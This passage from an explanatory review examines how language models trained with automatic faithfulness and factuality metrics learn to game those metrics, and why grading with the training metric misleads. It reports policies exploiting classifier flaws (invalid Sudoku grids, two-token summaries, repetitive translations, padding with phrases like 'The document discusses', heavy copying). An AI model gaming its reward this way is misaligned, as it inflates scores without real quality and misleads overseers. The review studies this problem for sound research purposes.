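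The training data is a problem here, as it was with XSum. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a commonly used dataset, only 24% of the human replies were faithful to the supplied knowledge, according to earlier studies cited in *Leftover Lunch* (2023). The replies also overlapped heavily with the wording of that knowledge. A model trained to imitate them can therefore learn both to invent information and to copy the supplied text.

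*Leftover Lunch* used coverage and density to measure how much trained chatbots copied. Models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia copied more than models trained on two other datasets. The paper's method, a form of offline reinforcement learning, produced lower density than imitation or a simpler reward-based method and improved the overall reward. So reward training doesn't always increase copying, at least when faithfulness isn't the only goal.

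*Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (2023) describes a reward that makes copying less attractive by multiplying three scores:

reward = faithfulness × coherence × engagingness

The reward multiplies a reply's scores for faithfulness, coherence and engagingness. A pasted sentence that scored 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 would get 0.24, while a reply that scored 0.8 on all three would get 0.51. Averaging the scores would put the two much closer, at 0.70 and 0.80. The method made the replies of Blenderbot, an open chatbot, significantly more faithful while preserving coherence and engagingness. However, Blenderbot was trained on these same qualities, and the scores came from automatic models, which may fail to detect dull replies.

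Scores like these can also guide a chatbot without serving as rewards. The system in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) uses three measures of how well a reply is grounded in the document to control what the model writes.

### How far the results apply to current assistants

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than current assistants, and many tested only one reply at a time. Summarization has more direct evidence, including human checks of whether the source supports each summary. The results above for knowledge-grounded dialogue are mainly automatic scores.

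*Copying Is Not Grounding* provides the closest recent evidence, though it covers single answers rather than conversations. Models with up to 9 billion parameters still learned to copy text or write empty sentences when trained on faithfulness alone. Better language skills therefore don't remove the incentive that led older chatbots to recite their personas. Newer dialogue work, such as the 2026 study of video role-playing, also combines rewards.

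In a conversation, an assistant may need to correct something it wrote earlier, which a reward for consistency with its previous turns could discourage. It may also need to ask a question before it can answer usefully, but a question contains no claim that a document could support. A reward that scores each reply separately can penalize these corrections and questions even if they improve the whole conversation.

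## Can a gain be trusted when it is measured with the metric used in training?

A gain on the training metric cannot be trusted without other evidence, because it shows only that the policy learned to raise that score. Part of the gain may come from better texts and part from texts whose scores are too high, and the score alone does not show how much each contributes.

Circular evaluation means grading a policy with the same metric that supplied its reward. In a weaker form, researchers use a second metric that shares the first one's underlying model or training data. The second metric tends to overrate the same texts as the first, so a rise in both is not much better evidence than a rise in one.

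### How much of a gain is real

Suppose a text's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the top-scoring text out of 16 raises the score by an average of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of that rise on average.

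Now suppose a second metric grades the chosen texts. Its score is also quality plus an error with a variance of 1.

| Measure | Average rise |
|---|---|
| Metric used for choosing | 2.50 |
| Second metric, with errors that correlate 0.8 with the first metric's | 2.25 |
| Second metric, with independent errors | 1.25 |
| True quality | 1.25 |

If the second metric's errors are independent of the first's, they still average zero after the choice, and the second metric shows the true gain. If they correlate at 0.8 with the first metric's errors, they average 0.8 × 1.25, or 1.0, and the second metric shows almost the whole inflated gain. In both cases, the second metric has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality on ordinary texts, so a standard test against human ratings can't show which version is the better check.

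In this model, the real share of the gain is the square of the correlation between score and quality, so a correlation of 0.71 means that half the gain is real. The entailment score that Maynez and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, so only about 18% of a gain would be real. The model is also optimistic because it assumes that quality always rises, whereas it fell in several of the training experiments. This can happen because reinforcement learning can make a system often produce texts that were too rare to appear among 16 ordinary samples.

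### Why tests on ordinary texts miss the problem

Researchers usually test a metric before they use it as a reward, but the test result is an average over many texts, so a flaw that affects one text in 2,000 hardly changes it. In the Sudoku experiment described in the first section, Pang and colleagues planted such a flaw in a classifier by labeling a few invalid grids ending in 7 as valid. The classifier was right on 99.3% of test grids, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers sampled separately. The test grids came from the same mislabeled data, so accepting such a grid could count as correct. The trained policy exploited the flaw, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid despite an average reward above 0.8.

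This can also happen without wrong labels. In another version, every grid in the classifier's data ended in 1, and the classifier was right on 96.5% of test grids. It wrongly accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. The test set could not have revealed this problem. A policy trained with this classifier as its reward again reached a reward above 0.8, though fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

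Pang and colleagues trained a policy to write one faithful summary of several articles, using a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy as the reward. More than 90% of the policy's summaries had at most two tokens, while the shortest summary in the classifier's data had seven, so nobody had tested the classifier on summaries that short.

Their translation experiment shows how evaluating with the training metric can hide a fault. Training on BLEURT, a learned score for translations, raised BLEURT from 63.9 to 65.5, but a simple count of repeated sequences showed that translations of long texts became more repetitive as training went on. Translations in which over 40% of three-token sequences were repeats averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, while those with under 20% averaged 42.3. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were as repetitive as the first group.

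A more informative test is to have people label texts the policy wrote after training and compare the metric with those labels. This is worth doing even for a metric that was not used in training. For example, ROUGE agreed with labelers only at chance level on summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' human-feedback policy.

### Searching for the highest score

Reference-free metrics are especially easy to optimize because they need only the source and the output. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that such a metric is equivalent to a text generator, since anyone can search for the text it scores highest. They did this for three metrics without training anything:

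- Prism-src scores a translation by the probability that a translation model gives it. Running that same model produces translations with nearly the highest possible scores.
- COMET-QE predicts human ratings of translations. The researchers used it to choose among another model's candidates. From German to English, this gave a score of 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in a 2019 competition.
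- QuestEval asks questions about both the article and the summary. The researchers built summaries by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised QuestEval most.

Texts built for one metric had the highest scores on that metric, but other metrics often rated them average or worse. On one of the two summarization datasets, the summaries built for QuestEval were among the lowest on ROUGE-2. Prism-src scored a mistranslation above the correct translation of a German sentence saying that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for "hangover" also means "tomcat", and the mistranslation, about a "powerful cat", scored −0.4, while the correct translation scored −1.6 (higher is better).

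Deutsch and colleagues then used each metric's top-scoring text as a reference and measured how closely other systems' outputs resembled it. On average, this resemblance correlated with the metric's own scores at 0.88 to 0.95. A system built on a model similar to the metric's therefore has an advantage, even if it wasn't trained on that metric.

No people rated the optimized texts, so the claim that they were mediocre depends on metrics like ROUGE and BLEURT. The researchers also treat it as a bias that QuestEval scored nearly all the systems above the human reference summaries, but these came from CNN/Daily Mail, where Stiennon and colleagues' trained labelers often had good reasons to prefer an article's opening sentences to the references. An earlier study of Prism-src, which Deutsch and colleagues discuss, found no sign that the metric's preference for similar systems distorted its rankings.

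They recommend using reference-free metrics to diagnose how a model behaves, not to measure progress. For overall quality, they would rather pay for human-written references. Such references are little help in judging faithfulness, which depends on the source. They are also hard to create for dialogue, which Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, give as one reason so many reference-free metrics have been developed.

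### Edits that raise factuality scores

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* tested six metrics: QuestEval, the entailment-based SummaC, the specialized checkers UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini prompted to rate consistency. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict human factuality labels from surface features such as word overlap. All six metrics did worse on the summaries that this classifier confidently got wrong, so part of their apparent skill comes from examples that can be judged from surface features.

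The next test compared corrections with harmless edits. People had fixed the errors in inaccurate summaries, which should raise the scores. QuestEval scores hardly changed after the corrections. For most of the other metrics, adding a random sentence from the source without fixing the error raised the score about as much as fixing it, or more.

Adding one of the empty phrases described earlier raised the scores of SummaC and the three specialized checkers by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a correction did. In a hand-picked example, adding "The document discusses" raised a MiniCheck score from 0.005 to 0.49.

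SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck work in different ways, but similar phrases raise all four scores. This is a problem when one of these metrics is the reward and another is the check, because if a policy learned to add such phrases, all four scores would probably rise.

GPT-4o-mini was much harder to mislead with these phrases, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. The researchers tested it on an existing dataset of documents altered to contradict well-known facts. In 3.1% of cases, it rated a true but unsupported summary above one that the altered document supported, compared with 0.2% for unaltered documents. Its ratings on such sources therefore partly measure whether a summary is true rather than whether the source supports it.

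### Training on one factuality metric and grading with another

In *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained on two factuality metrics separately and scored every model with both, which makes the paper a useful test. BARTScore uses a language model to measure how probable a summary is given the article. DAE checks whether the article supports the grammatical relations in a summary, such as who did what, and reports the score of the least supported one.

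They used contrastive learning instead of reinforcement learning. An existing summarizer wrote several candidates for each of 1,000 articles, and the metric ranked them. For every pair of candidates, training minimized

max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + margin)

where f is the model's log-probability for a summary, adjusted for length, and the margin grows with the distance between the two in the ranking. The loss is zero once the model prefers the better candidate by at least the margin. An imitation loss was added with a much smaller weight. One expert then judged 100 summaries per model on CNN/Daily Mail and 200 on XSum.

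| Dataset | Trained on | BARTScore | DAE | ROUGE-1 | Judged faithful | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE | −1.43 | 36.3 | 45.8 | 76% | 4.17 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | −0.78 | 88.9 | 41.1 | 99% | 3.96 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DAE | −0.80 | 89.5 | 42.2 | 99% | 4.04 |
| XSum | ROUGE | −2.42 | 32.8 | 47.3 | 38% | 3.25 |
| XSum | BARTScore | −1.87 | 37.5 | 41.9 | 51% | 3.50 |
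| XSum | DAE | −2.38 | 40.9 | 44.4 | 50% | 3.29 |

The expert's judgements confirm that training on either metric produced more faithful summaries than training on ROUGE. But the size of the gain on a metric poorly predicted the size of the gain in human judgements. On CNN/Daily Mail, DAE rose by 53 points in both cases, while the share of summaries judged faithful rose by 23. On XSum, training on DAE raised that share by 12 points, but BARTScore, the held-out metric, barely changed. A held-out metric can therefore stay flat when summaries have improved, just as it can rise when they haven't.

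Chern and colleagues did not measure copying. On CNN/Daily Mail, 99% of the summaries were rated faithful, but we would expect that from a model that mostly copies, so the result doesn't show that the model became better at stating facts in its own words. They also didn't rate summaries from the models before this training, so part of the gap may have come from ROUGE training making summaries less faithful.

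### Judges from other model families

Recent studies often use a large language model as the judge, preferably from a different developer than the reward model. This avoids the most obvious overlap, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked language models whether summaries were supported by their articles. The models matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries.

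If each judge is right 72% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree about 60% of the time. They actually agree 89% of the time, so about four fifths of one judge's errors are also the other's. Some of these shared "errors" are probably mistakes in the human labels, because human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Even so, Gehrmann concludes that the two models rely on similar features of the text.

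A study can also use two model families and still be partly circular. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) used labels from two Qwen models and a Gemma model to train a reward model to detect reasoning steps that the supplied documents don't support. They then trained policies with the reward model and graded the policies' reasoning with one Qwen and one Gemma judge. The Qwen judge had also helped label the reward model's training data.

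For the smallest policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, the Qwen judge's faithfulness score was 63.6 after training on correct answers alone and 74.6 with the reward model added. The Gemma judge's scores were similar, but for the reasons above, that agreement is weak evidence. The rise in answer scores is better evidence because those scores depend on known correct answers. On deductive questions, the smallest policy's answer score rose from 53.5 to 56.0, and the two larger policies also improved.

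Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a fast version of VeriScore, run by a Llama model, in their training reward and the original VeriScore, with its own models, in the final evaluation. Using different models guards against the quirks of one model but not against faults in VeriScore's procedure. The researchers acknowledge that training may have fitted the policy to what VeriScore scores highly.

### What graded the main experiments

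The table lists what each study used as a reward, what it used to grade the results, and whether people checked the trained models' texts.

| Study | Trained on | Automatic grading | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | ROUGE-L | ROUGE | Readability and relevance |
| Li, Lei and colleagues | BERTScore | BERTScore, ROUGE | Relevance and fluency |
| Scialom and colleagues | ROUGE-L and question answering | The same scores | Readability and relevance |
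| Stiennon and colleagues | Learned human preferences | Reward model, ROUGE | Overall preference, coverage, accuracy |
| Nan and colleagues | QUALS | QAGS, FactCC, ROUGE | Faithfulness and informativeness |
| Roit and colleagues | Entailment | The same classifier, Q², ROUGE | Faithfulness, main idea, conciseness |
| Chern and colleagues | BARTScore or DAE | Both metrics, ROUGE | Faithfulness, coherence, relevance (one rater) |
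| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | VeriScore and a Llama judge | VeriScore with other models, GPT-4o | None |
| *Beyond Overlap Metrics* | ROUGE, BERTScore, length and a GPT-4-based rating | ROUGE, BERTScore, a consistency checker, a preference model | None reported |
| Pham and colleagues | Labels from Qwen and Gemma | Qwen and Gemma judges, correct answers | None reported for the trained policies |
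| *Copying Is Not Grounding* | A faithfulness checker | Two other checkers, Gemma and Mistral judges | Faithfulness and overall preference |

Whenever people checked the faithfulness of models trained on a consistency score, they found some improvement, so the gains were not purely artifacts of the metric. But the metric could still be a very inaccurate measure of the final texts' quality. Roit and colleagues' classifier accepted 94.7% of the summaries, while raters found only 56.6% fully supported. Both figures had risen by about 30 points during training.

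The three studies without human checks are all recent. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* used a preference model with 72 billion parameters instead of people because it had matched human reliability in earlier tests. Those tests did not include texts from the paper's own policy, which is the gap Pang and colleagues' experiments exposed.

### Held-out metrics and matched comparisons

A held-out metric is most useful when it measures something the reward doesn't. If the reward is the share of supported claims, a second metric for supported claims will also favor short texts, even if it uses a different model. Counts of words, refusals and repeated sequences are easy to compute and harder to game in the same way.

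Researchers also have to avoid using the held-out metric to make any decisions about the model. If they train 16 versions of a policy and publish the one with the highest held-out score, they inflate that score, as in the best-of-16 example. The inflation is smaller if the versions perform similarly. Using the held-out score to choose when to stop training also inflates it. Chern and colleagues used the training metric for that choice.

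Matched comparisons remove the benefit of a known exploit. Ladhak and colleagues compared summarizers with controls that copied just as much, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated which summaries people would prefer if they were all the same length. Matching can't correct for an exploit that nobody has noticed. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, for example, Llama wrote sentences like "A film was made.", which would have passed a check matched for copying.

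### Human ratings and their limits

Blind human ratings are the best check available, because the policy could not learn the raters' individual mistakes during training. But raters often disagree about faithfulness. In Roit and colleagues' study, all three raters gave the same answer on only 60% of summaries and split two to one on the rest, so any two raters agreed about 73% of the time. Raters answering at random with the same proportion of "yes" answers would have agreed about 55% of the time.

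Random disagreement between raters mostly hides gains rather than creating them. Suppose each rater independently misjudges 16% of summaries, equally often in both directions, which would produce 73% agreement. A real gain of 20 points would then measure about 14 points. Errors in the training metric, however, make a gain look larger.

Small samples also make gains hard to confirm. With 100 summaries per model, about half of them faithful, the difference between two models has a standard error of 7 points. Confirming a 5-point gain would take about 800 summaries per model, although asking people to compare two summaries of the same article can reduce that number. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues skipped human evaluation because of its cost, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 800 answers from each of two models would cost $6,400, which seems affordable for a project that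 used about 70 high-end processors.

Training and clear definitions can improve agreement between annotators. Pham and colleagues taught annotators a list of specific error types and asked them to judge single reasoning steps. The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, even though the researchers had picked examples on which language models disagreed. The same calculation gives roughly 0.4 for Roit and colleagues' raters. The tasks differ, though, and a single step is probably easier to judge than a whole summary.

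Adding raters doesn't correct mistakes that all the raters share, such as the shortcut that the labelers in Ziegler et al. seem to have taken. Human evaluation can therefore be circular too, unless the final raters are independent of the people whose judgements shaped the reward.
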